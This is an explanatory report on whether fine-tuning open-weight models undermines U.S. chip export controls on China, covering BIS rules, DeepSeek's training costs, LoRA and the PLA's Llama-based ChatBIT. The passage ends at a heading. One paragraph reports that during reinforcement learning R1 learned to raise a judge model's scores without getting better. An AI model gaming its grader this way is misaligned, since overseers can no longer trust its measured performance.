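# Can China get round U.S. chip export controls by fine-tuning open AI models?

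## What the chip controls restrict, and how fine-tuning could get round them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The U.S. government wants to slow China's military use of AI, and it chose to restrict chips because developers need thousands of them to train the largest models. But some companies publish their trained models for anyone to download. A developer who starts from one of these models skips the stage of training that takes the most chips. The developer then adapts the model to a particular task, which is called fine-tuning and can sometimes be done with one chip. If fine-tuning gives China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), what they want from AI, the chip controls become less effective. How much less depends on what the controls cover, what the government meant them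 to achieve, and what kind of military system the PLA wants.

### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the U.S. Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They restrict high-performance chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and computers that contain them. They also restrict the equipment and U.S. expertise that Chinese factories need to make modern chips. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set the threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, with separate limits for memory chips. The rules also cover some chips made in foreign factories with U.S. technology or software. BIS set a "presumption of denial" for most applications to send the restricted chips to China, which means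 that officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited their use in designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and in surveilling Chinese citizens. Large AI models hardly figured in that list, but when BIS revised the rule a year later (Federal Register, 2023), it linked advanced chips to the training of advanced AI models, and those models to China's aim of overtaking the United States militarily. The law firm Akin, in *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors*, read the revision as largely an attempt to hold back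 "frontier" models, the most capable in existence at a given time. A further revision in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

President Trump then loosened the rules for one class of chip. According to a legal summary on JD Supra (2026), he announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the U.S. government. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into force in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments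 to China* (2026) reports that, among other conditions, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a seller may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to U.S. customers.

Few H200 chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 of "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, though most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers of licensed chips from the H200's generation reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. By then several large Chinese internet companies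 had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Express, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Beijing limits imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. On 17 November Nvidia, the main user of the licensing route, told investors that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason, and the route remains legally open.

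In the same week, the government tightened a different part of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the threshold to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which gives a useful idea of the scale that worries the government. That is less than a tenth of the 10,000 H200s that individual Chinese companies obtained under licence, but several hundred times what a small fine-tuning job needs.

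Congress has not yet turned any of its recent chip bills into law. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote use of restricted chips (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Three other bills are to be included in the annual defence bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict what foreign toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML can sell to Chinese chip factories. Both chambers still have to vote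 on the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. As Eastland describes them, the three bills cover chips, access to chips or the machines that make them, and none deals with AI models that are already public.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A language model that fits on a laptop has several billion of them. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until it does what they want, usually in stages.

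Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. A language model goes through trillions of words of text, predicting each next word, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make its predictions a little better. A model that reliably finishes the sentence "Preheat the oven to" has learned something about cooking as well as grammar, and over trillions of words it learns something about most subjects. Image models acquire general abilities in a similar way from very many pictures. The result is a base model, which can be adapted into many different tools. A hospital can turn it into a program that drafts discharge letters, and a bank can turn the same model into one that sorts complaints.

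Fine-tuning is the further training that makes those tools, and it uses far fewer examples than pretraining. A hotel chain might train a model on 5,000 guest emails and its staff's replies until the model answers in the chain's manner. This changes the weights slightly. Nearly everything the model can do with language came from pretraining, which the hotel chain did not pay for.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers. When someone asks a chatbot what to cook with leftover rice, the company behind it runs the model on its own chips. One answer takes very little computing power, but a service with millions of users needs many chips.

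Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, however fast the chips perform them. Large models take 10^25 operations or more. A single chip such as the H100 performs at best about 10^15 operations a second, so it would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years, to train such a model. Ten thousand of these chips would, in the ideal case, finish in twelve days. A developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, but only within limits, so large-scale pretraining is out of reach for anyone with a handful of chips.

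An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. A downloaded copy keeps working even if the website that offered it closes.

### The argument of Henderson and colleagues

The case against the controls starts from the premise that they do restrict China's supply of chips. China's own factories do not make up the shortfall. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts Huawei's 2026 output at a reported 750,000 of its newest AI chips, which is less than 1% of the computing capacity that its U.S. competitors produce. A chip shortage affects pretraining most, as the arithmetic above shows. Licensed H200s ease the shortage without ending it, so the controls slow pretraining in China but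 do not stop it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a laboratory in Beijing can download the result of pretraining that took thousands of chips, without owning the chips itself. The laboratory still has to adapt the model, but that may take very few chips. Chip controls therefore restrict pretraining, which the developer has already done, much more than they restrict fine-tuning.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), mostly at Stanford University, made this argument in *Self-Destructing Models*. They first posted the paper in November 2022, weeks after the first controls, and published a revised version in August 2023. They accepted that export controls on hardware may help to restrict pretraining, but wrote that once a model's weights are available, the controls do not necessarily restrict "inference-time computing and small-scale adaptation".

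One technical reason they thought so was the adapter, a small set of extra weights. The developer trains only these and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, which reduces the calculation and memory that fine-tuning takes. Another was quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes of memory; at 4 bits they take up 3.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The 2023 version of the paper cites an open-source project that used such methods to run versions of Llama, a language model from Meta, on a MacBook Pro.

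The paper also gives an example of how a published general-purpose model can fall outside a control on a specialised product. In 2020 BIS restricted exports of software that automatically analyses satellite and aerial images, but only if the software meets four narrow criteria, including a graphical interface and a particular way of normalising the images. Henderson and colleagues pointed out that general-purpose models do not meet these criteria, and that somebody had already adapted CLIP, an open model that matches images with text, to satellite imagery using only open-source software.

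Parts of the argument have aged better than others. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people could run or adapt "even the largest" models on everyday hardware. Open models have since grown, and a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, several times what one H200 can hold. Adapting a model of that size takes a server full of chips at the least, though still far fewer than pretraining it. Their further suggestion, that hardware controls may no longer prevent large-scale deployment, is weaker. A laptop serves one person. Bresnick argues that the PLA needs advanced chips to run language models and to combine streams of sensor data, so a shortage can limit how widely it uses a model that it obtained for nothing. The claim about small-scale adaptation stands, and it is the one that matters most here. (Henderson and colleagues went on to propose training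 models so that they resist harmful fine-tuning.)

Fine-tuning is also limited by what the base model can already do. A few thousand examples can teach a model a vocabulary, a format or a specialist subject, but they usually can't supply general ability that it didn't gain in pretraining. How useful an adapted model is to the PLA therefore depends largely on how good the best published models are.

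### Two meanings of "circumvent"

Circumventing the controls can mean breaking the rules or defeating their purpose while obeying them. Downloading published weights and fine-tuning them is the second kind, because no chip crosses the border and nobody has to apply for a licence. BIS wrote a control on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025 but never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight. A developer may forbid military use in its model's licence, but ignoring that licence breaches private terms without violating the chip controls. Henderson and colleagues doubted that a developer could enforce such terms in a country whose courts would not help.

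Smuggling chips into China and renting them in other countries' data centres are separate routes from fine-tuning. They provide more chips, which can be used for pretraining, whereas fine-tuning needs fewer chips.

Whether fine-tuning defeats the purpose of the controls depends on what that purpose is. If it is to keep China from training frontier models, as BIS stressed in 2023, then a PLA institute that adapts someone else's older model has not defeated it. But the longer 2022 list included radar, jamming, logistics and military planning, and by that standard the same institute may have obtained exactly what the government wanted to withhold. Bresnick offers a more modest standard, treating the controls as a way to give the U.S. military more time. On that view, the question is how much fine-tuning shortens the delay.

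### Three levels of military capability

The answer also differs with the kind of military capability in question, and three levels are worth keeping apart.

Narrow tasks need the least computing power. A program that spots ships in satellite photographs or vehicles in drone video can be quite small. In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Gupta and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, dispute the idea that the danger of an AI system grows with the computing power behind it. They point to Ukraine's armed forces, which use models with only millions of weights on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Bresnick, who favours stricter controls, agrees that computer vision does not necessarily need advanced chips. Developers could often train such models from scratch on hardware that the controls hardly affect, so it is doubtful whether fine-tuning circumvents anything here. Starting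 from published weights would mainly save them time and reduce the number of hand-labelled images they need.

General-purpose assistants are language models that answer an officer's questions, summarise intelligence reports or draft plans. Nobody can build a good one from scratch with a few chips, because its general ability comes from pretraining. Published weights therefore make the greatest difference for these assistants, and the argument of Henderson and colleagues applies most directly to them. The controls still have some effect, because the PLA needs chips to run an assistant for thousands of users at once.

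Frontier capability is what only the most capable models at a given time can do. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the uses of advanced models it fears, including more effective weapons of mass destruction and coordinated cyber-espionage. The threshold of about 750 chips fits this level of capability because training or running such models takes large clusters. Fine-tuning can give the PLA frontier capability only if a developer, American or Chinese, publishes weights that are already close to the frontier.

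## What it costs to pretrain and to fine-tune: DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the training costs of two related models, which allows a comparison of the cost of pretraining with the cost of the training that follows. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model. In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, rather than pretraining a new one. It used Nvidia's H800 chip, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for both models. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the first controls and could sell it there until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023.

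### A rule of thumb for training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can estimate training compute from the number of tokens and the number of weights:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computing power AI models take, derives the six in its guide *Estimation*. When a model processes a token, it does one multiplication and one addition for each weight, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more. A second pass through the same data doubles the total.

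V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. Another expert works on every token. V3 has 671 billion weights in all, but only 37 billion are active at a time, and the rule of thumb counts only those.

### Pretraining V3

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The rule of thumb gives:

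6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Pretraining V3 would take 18 times as much computation if the model used all its weights for every token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 2,048 H800s for a little under two months, or 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and V3's own post-training took only 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek calculated that the full 2.788 million hours cost $5.576 million. That figure covers V3's official training but excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which DeepSeek compared designs and data.

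The figures behind this cost are consistent, although many commentators found it implausibly low. An H800 can do about 1.5 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so V3's chips must have run at about 23% of their top speed, according to the calculation in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. That is a modest rate, so if anything the run used a lot of chip time for the amount of computation it did. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently because most of the experts sit on different chips, which have to keep sending each other data. The H800's slower links made this worse, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to keep the chips calculating while data moved between them. The slower links don't affect a fine-tuning job that fits on one chip.

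A model's quality depends on training methods as well as the number of chips. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as V3 but did markedly worse on tests, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to V3's better methods. As methods improve, the same chips produce a better base model, and if its developer publishes the weights, everyone who fine-tunes it benefits.

### From V3 to R1

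DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The computing cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted. *DeepSeek-R1* also explains what the money paid for.

The team first trained V3's base model with reinforcement learning alone and named the result R1-Zero. At each training step the model received 32 problems in maths, programming, science or logic and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program checked the attempts and gave a reward of 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one. It added a second reward, with the same weight, for keeping to the right format. The training program then compared the attempts at each problem with one another:

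advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and only correctness counts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely, and it limits how much the model can change in one update. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore works much better on a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

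R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its answers were difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable worked solutions, and applied reinforcement learning again. The team then used the resulting model to write solutions to many problems, kept the correct ones, and added some general material to make a set of about 800,000 examples. It fine-tuned the base model on this set and applied a last, shorter round of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

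| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **From V3 to R1 in total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

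Turning V3 into R1 took about 5% as much computing as training V3. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips, a quarter of the cluster that pretrained V3, for about eight days on R1-Zero and a little over three on R1. That was about a fifth of the time pretraining V3 took. Cluster size also matters legally, because the U.S. rule of November 2026 on remote access applies from about 750 H100s. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a Chinese company could rent 512 H800s abroad without reaching the threshold, but a cluster the size of V3's would be well over it.

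Even so, 147,000 GPU-hours is equal to running one chip for about 17 years, so the controls would be a real obstacle to a laboratory that wanted to repeat R1's reinforcement learning with a handful of chips.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more than the token count suggests

Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples was a small part of the bill. Before DeepSeek gave details, Epoch AI assumed about 8,000 tokens per example, or 6.4 billion tokens in all. Guo and colleagues later reported an average of 5,355 tokens, which makes about 4.3 billion. Two passes through Epoch AI's larger figure take:

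6 × 37 billion × 12.8 billion ≈ 2.8 × 10^21 operations

The fine-tuning is less than a thousandth the size of V3's pretraining. Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and at that rate the fine-tuning would take about 2,300 GPU-hours and cost $4,600.

Token counts also understate how much computing reinforcement learning takes. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Epoch AI estimated their average length at 4,000 tokens, which gives 21 billion tokens. At V3's pretraining speed, processing that much ordinary text would take under 4,000 chip-hours. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, about 26 times as many. If the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, the factor would still be 13.

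Most of the extra time goes into writing the attempts. Ordinary training text already exists, so a chip can process all the tokens of a document at once. The model has to write an attempt one token at a time, with a new pass through the model for each, because each token depends on those before it. Chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. Some attempts run to tens of thousands of tokens, and training on a batch can't start until the longest ones are finished. DeepSeek's system also spent time moving models in and out of the chips' memory between the phases of each step.

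Before DeepSeek published the cost of getting from V3 to R1, Epoch AI guessed it was about $1 million, which was three to four times too high. Based on DeepSeek's earlier work, Epoch AI had assumed 1,024 problems per step with 64 attempts at each, or about 100 times as many attempts as DeepSeek made. The error in the total was much smaller because each attempt cost far more than Epoch AI had assumed.

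After the cheap stage, fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, the model scored 78.1% on the AIME, a U.S. mathematics competition for high-school students. The last round of reinforcement learning raised the score only to 79.8% in the finished R1, though it did much more for the model's general helpfulness as a chatbot. The expensive part was getting correct worked solutions. Anyone who already has them can train on them for a few thousand dollars. Epoch AI suggested that this may be why companies such as OpenAI keep their models' full reasoning secret. The low cost also makes distillation, or training on another model's outputs, attractive.

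### What the totals leave out

Neither of DeepSeek's totals includes salaries. The $294,000 for training R1 also excludes the team's earlier tests of its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion weights, which ran on a separate set of A100 chips. It excludes the work of the people who rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style and checked the results, and of those who labelled data for the later stages. DeepSeek also reported that the team never had to return to an earlier saved version during V3's final run. A less experienced team could not count on that, and a failed pretraining run can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips.

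For a small fine-tuning project the proportions are reversed. A failed run sets the developer back only a few hours, so most of the money goes to finding good examples, paying people who know the subject and testing the model, none of which the chip controls affect. The $2 rent is also an assumed price. A Chinese buyer who has to go through smugglers or wait for a licence may pay much more for large numbers of chips, but the difference hardly matters to someone who needs only one.

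### How LoRA and QLoRA fit fine-tuning onto one chip

A laboratory with one or two chips is usually limited by memory more than by time. For each weight it adjusts, the training program stores the weight itself (2 bytes at 16-bit precision) and the gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the next adjustment (another 2 bytes). Most programs also keep two running averages of earlier gradients, at 4 bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per weight, or 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights and 780 gigabytes for one with 65 billion.

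Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It is the best-known form of the adapters that Henderson and colleagues had in mind.

1. The developer freezes the pretrained weights, so that training cannot change them. A model stores most of its weights in large tables. One table, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights.
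2. Beside W the developer adds two thin tables. A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the number in W.
3. Where the model used to calculate Wx for an input x, it now calculates Wx + BAx. B starts out full of zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.
4. The training program adjusts only A and B.

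Multiplying B by A produces a table as large as W, but of a simple kind called "low-rank". LoRA works when the change a task requires is simple enough to take this form, as it often is.

Frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, so each takes up 2 bytes of memory instead of 12. For a model with 7 billion weights, memory use falls from 84 gigabytes to about 15, plus some working space. Computation falls much less, because every token still has to go forwards and backwards through the frozen weights.

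In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington reduced memory use further with QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at 4 bits each. The program converts each group of weights back to 16 bits just before using it, then discards the converted copy. A and B stay at the higher precision. A model with 65 billion weights shrinks from 130 gigabytes to about 33, and Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model of that size in a day on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

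That result was impressive in 2023 but is now routine. Free software such as Hugging Face's PEFT library implements both methods, and newer chips have more memory. One H200 has 141 gigabytes, enough to hold a model of about 200 billion weights at 4 bits and still have memory left for the fine-tuning computation. V3 and R1 each take up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits, so they need at least three H200s.

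If the hotel chain's 5,000 emails have 500 tokens each and it trains a model with 7 billion weights on them three times, the rule of thumb gives about 3 × 10^17 operations. An H100 would take roughly a quarter of an hour at 30% to 50% of its top speed, the usual range in large training runs. DeepSeek also used its 800,000 examples to fine-tune a series of smaller open models, and the same chip would need between one and three weeks for one with 7 billion weights. V3's pretraining took about ten million times as many operations as the hotel chain's job would, and no plausible limit on chip exports could prevent a job that small.

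### What fine-tuning adds and what it does not

A cheap training method matters for the controls only if it produces a useful model. V3 and R1 are good models to compare because they share the same base model and Guo and colleagues gave both the same tests. V3's scores are for the finished version, which had its own brief post-training.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths, % correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
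| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among human competitors) | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions, % correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, % solved) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, % correct) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, % correct) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (obscure facts, % correct) | 68.0 | 63.7 |

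R1 improved most over V3 on the kinds of tasks it was trained on. DeepSeek trained it on maths and programming contest problems, and its scores there rose sharply. DeepSeek applied little reinforcement learning to real software projects, because checking the answers takes so long, and the gain was small. R1's knowledge of facts barely changed. MMLU leaves little room for improvement above 90%, so the two tests of obscure facts are better evidence, and R1 did slightly better than V3 on one and slightly worse on the other. A model's knowledge of the world comes almost entirely from pretraining.

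The same pattern appeared in older models. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, asked whether developers could use fine-tuning to avoid laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute. They compared three families of models from 2021 and 2022 with their base models. Flan and Bloomz had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Minerva to do mathematics. In all three cases the fine-tuning took less than 10% of the compute used for pretraining, and they put the usual share at under 1%, and sometimes under 0.01%. Fine-tuning could raise scores a great deal, particularly on narrow tasks, but they concluded that it seldom adds much general ability.

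They also estimated how much extra training it would take to make a model better in general, measured by its error in predicting text, which falls slowly as compute rises. Under a well-known formula for that relationship, compute has to grow by 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1, or about 14.4%, for the error to fall by 2%, the smallest drop they could reliably tell from chance. They therefore proposed that a law should count fine-tuning once it uses more than 15% of the original compute.

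R1 fits that proposal badly. Its post-training took about 5% of V3's compute, a third of the proposed limit, yet doubled the model's score in competition maths. Pistillo and Villalobos mention that a little of the right training can sometimes have large effects, but R1 is a much bigger exception than the models they examined. Their conclusion holds up well for knowledge, but for reasoning, the R1 results suggest that a strong base model may have abilities that modest further training can bring out.

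Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a reliable way to mark answers. A program can check the solution to an equation or run code against a set of tests. For tasks without such a check, DeepSeek used a second model as the judge, and found that R1 could learn to get higher scores from the judge without improving. In one experiment the judge's scores went up while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. The team therefore limited this part of the training to a few hundred steps. Much military work, such as judging whether a landing plan is sound, also lacks a reliable way to mark answers. Target recognition, code-breaking exercises and the search for software flaws are easier to mark and more likely to benefit.

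### The growing share of post-training

Post-training took only 0.2% of the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. R1 raised the share to about 5%. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2, a successor, had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. Some U.S. companies were already devoting a much larger share to post-training. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining, using a cluster of 200,000 chips.

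Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw this shift, then in its early stages, as a problem for governments because chip controls and laws with compute thresholds both assume that models improve mainly through larger-scale pretraining. Caputo argued that if improvement comes from other kinds of training, or from letting models reason for longer, more companies can take part and regulators can no longer rely on watching a few giant training runs. Several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest pretraining runs at the time, though Caputo acknowledged that others disputed how serious this was.

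The shift both weakens and strengthens the chip controls. A developer who downloads a strong base model can now gain more from further training than seemed possible in 2023, and R1 shows how much 512 chips can do. However, post-training alone now takes thousands of chips for the most capable models. A Chinese laboratory that uses free weights can skip pretraining but still needs the chips for post-training.

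However, those chips do not all have to be in one place or of the best quality. Generating the model's attempts at problems is a form of inference, which a developer can split among many separate machines, as long as each machine or small group of machines can hold a copy of the model. Slow links between the groups matter far less than in pretraining. A laboratory with scattered older chips could use them for reinforcement learning even if it could not use them to pretrain a model like V3.

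## ChatBIT: a military question-answering model built on Meta's Llama

ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions, is the best-known example of PLA researchers fine-tuning an American open-weight model. They adapted it from one of Meta's Llama models, probably with less than a thousandth of the computing used to turn DeepSeek-V3 into R1. The chip controls did nothing to stop them, but it is less clear that the PLA gained much.

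### The paper of June 2024

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT and appeared in a journal published by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three of its six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably gave the model its name, and one works at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, belong to separate institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

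The team wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material such as news sites, social media and technical papers. Zhang and colleagues wrote that existing language models made up too many facts for the armed forces to rely on them directly in this work. To fix this, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 dialogue records about military subjects that they had collected from the internet.

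*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters article by Pomfret and Pang, brought the paper to wide attention in November 2024. It described ChatBIT as a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and for giving reliable information to operational decision-makers. ChatBIT's developers wrote that after technical improvements they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but their published tests cover only question answering.

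In the original abstract, Zhang and colleagues named the base model as LLaMA-13B, Meta's name for the 13-billion-weight model in the first Llama family, released in February 2023. Llama 2 came out that July under its own name, and some accounts of the paper confuse the two. Pomfret and Pang's report has "Llama 13B" in the version carried by the Swiss site Swissinfo, but "Llama 2 13B" in TRT World's version, *Keeping Beijing out of cookie jar*. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, also traced the model to Llama 2. When the ChatBIT paper appeared, its base model was 16 months old and Meta had replaced it twice.

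### The "90% as capable" claim

Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, and that its makers had not explained how they defined performance. The paper's abstract does name the measures, and the only rival it names is Vicuna-13B. The 90% figure almost certainly comes from a different claim by Vicuna's makers.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced the Vicuna model, which a group of mostly American university researchers made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. To test it, they wrote 80 questions, collected answers from several chatbots and had GPT-4 mark each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. ChatGPT then ran mainly on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, which was only the judge. The group called the exercise "fun and non-scientific".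 Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, nevertheless wrote that Vicuna allegedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance. Beating Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that ChatBIT comes close to GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two models on four standard scores. Each measures how much the wording of a model's answer overlaps with that of a reference answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

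| Score | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | short runs of words in the answer that also occur in the reference | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | single words that the two share | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | pairs of neighbouring words that the two share | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both | 1.59 |

These leads are small, and the scores do not measure what the team set out to improve. If the reference answer is "The base has two runways" and a model answers "The base has three runways", four of the five words match, so the answer gets 80% on ROUGE-1 despite getting wrong the number an analyst would need. A correct answer in different words could score close to zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but overlap scores can't establish that. A model trained on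 military dialogues will also tend to pick up their phrasing, which raises its scores even if its answers are no more accurate.

The paper's sample answers are a little more informative. According to Cheung, ChatBIT accurately described the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. When asked how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to combat effectiveness, ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis and Vicuna a superficial one. Cheung concluded from these results that ChatBIT was a powerful model, which seems generous because authors choose their own examples and Vicuna was a general chatbot with no military training.

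### An estimate of the computing

Reuters could not confirm how much computing power ChatBIT used, but the rule of thumb for training compute gives a reasonable idea. Assume that each record has 500 tokens and that the model went through the whole set three times. That makes 150 million tokens, and the fine-tuning takes:

6 × 13 billion × 150 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

An H100 running at 30% to 50% of its top speed would finish in 7 to 11 hours, or roughly half a day. Meta pretrained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, which takes:

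6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10^22 operations

That is nearly 7,000 times as much, and would keep the same H100 busy for five to eight years.

Both estimates can be checked against figures from LMSYS. It put the pretraining of LLaMA-13B at 135,000 GPU-hours. Meta used A100s, so each chip must have run at about half its top speed, which is normal for a large training run. The fine-tuning estimate looks too low. Fine-tuning Vicuna on 70,000 conversations took eight A100s one day, or 192 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 records would take about 270 hours on one A100, while the rule of thumb gives 20 to 35.

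Vicuna's long conversations probably explain much of the gap. LMSYS let the model take in up to 2,048 tokens at a time and split longer conversations into pieces. It also saved memory by repeating part of the calculation. If the ChatBIT team's records were as long and its methods similar, the job would take one H100 three to four days instead of half a day. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, it would still cost less than $200.

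The ChatBIT team may not have needed a restricted chip. Cheung describes LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, as crucial to Chinese military work on Llama, citing the ChatBIT paper. The frozen weights of LLaMA-13B take 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can fine-tune a model of that size, though it would take days or weeks.

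### Pineau's doubt and Meta's reply

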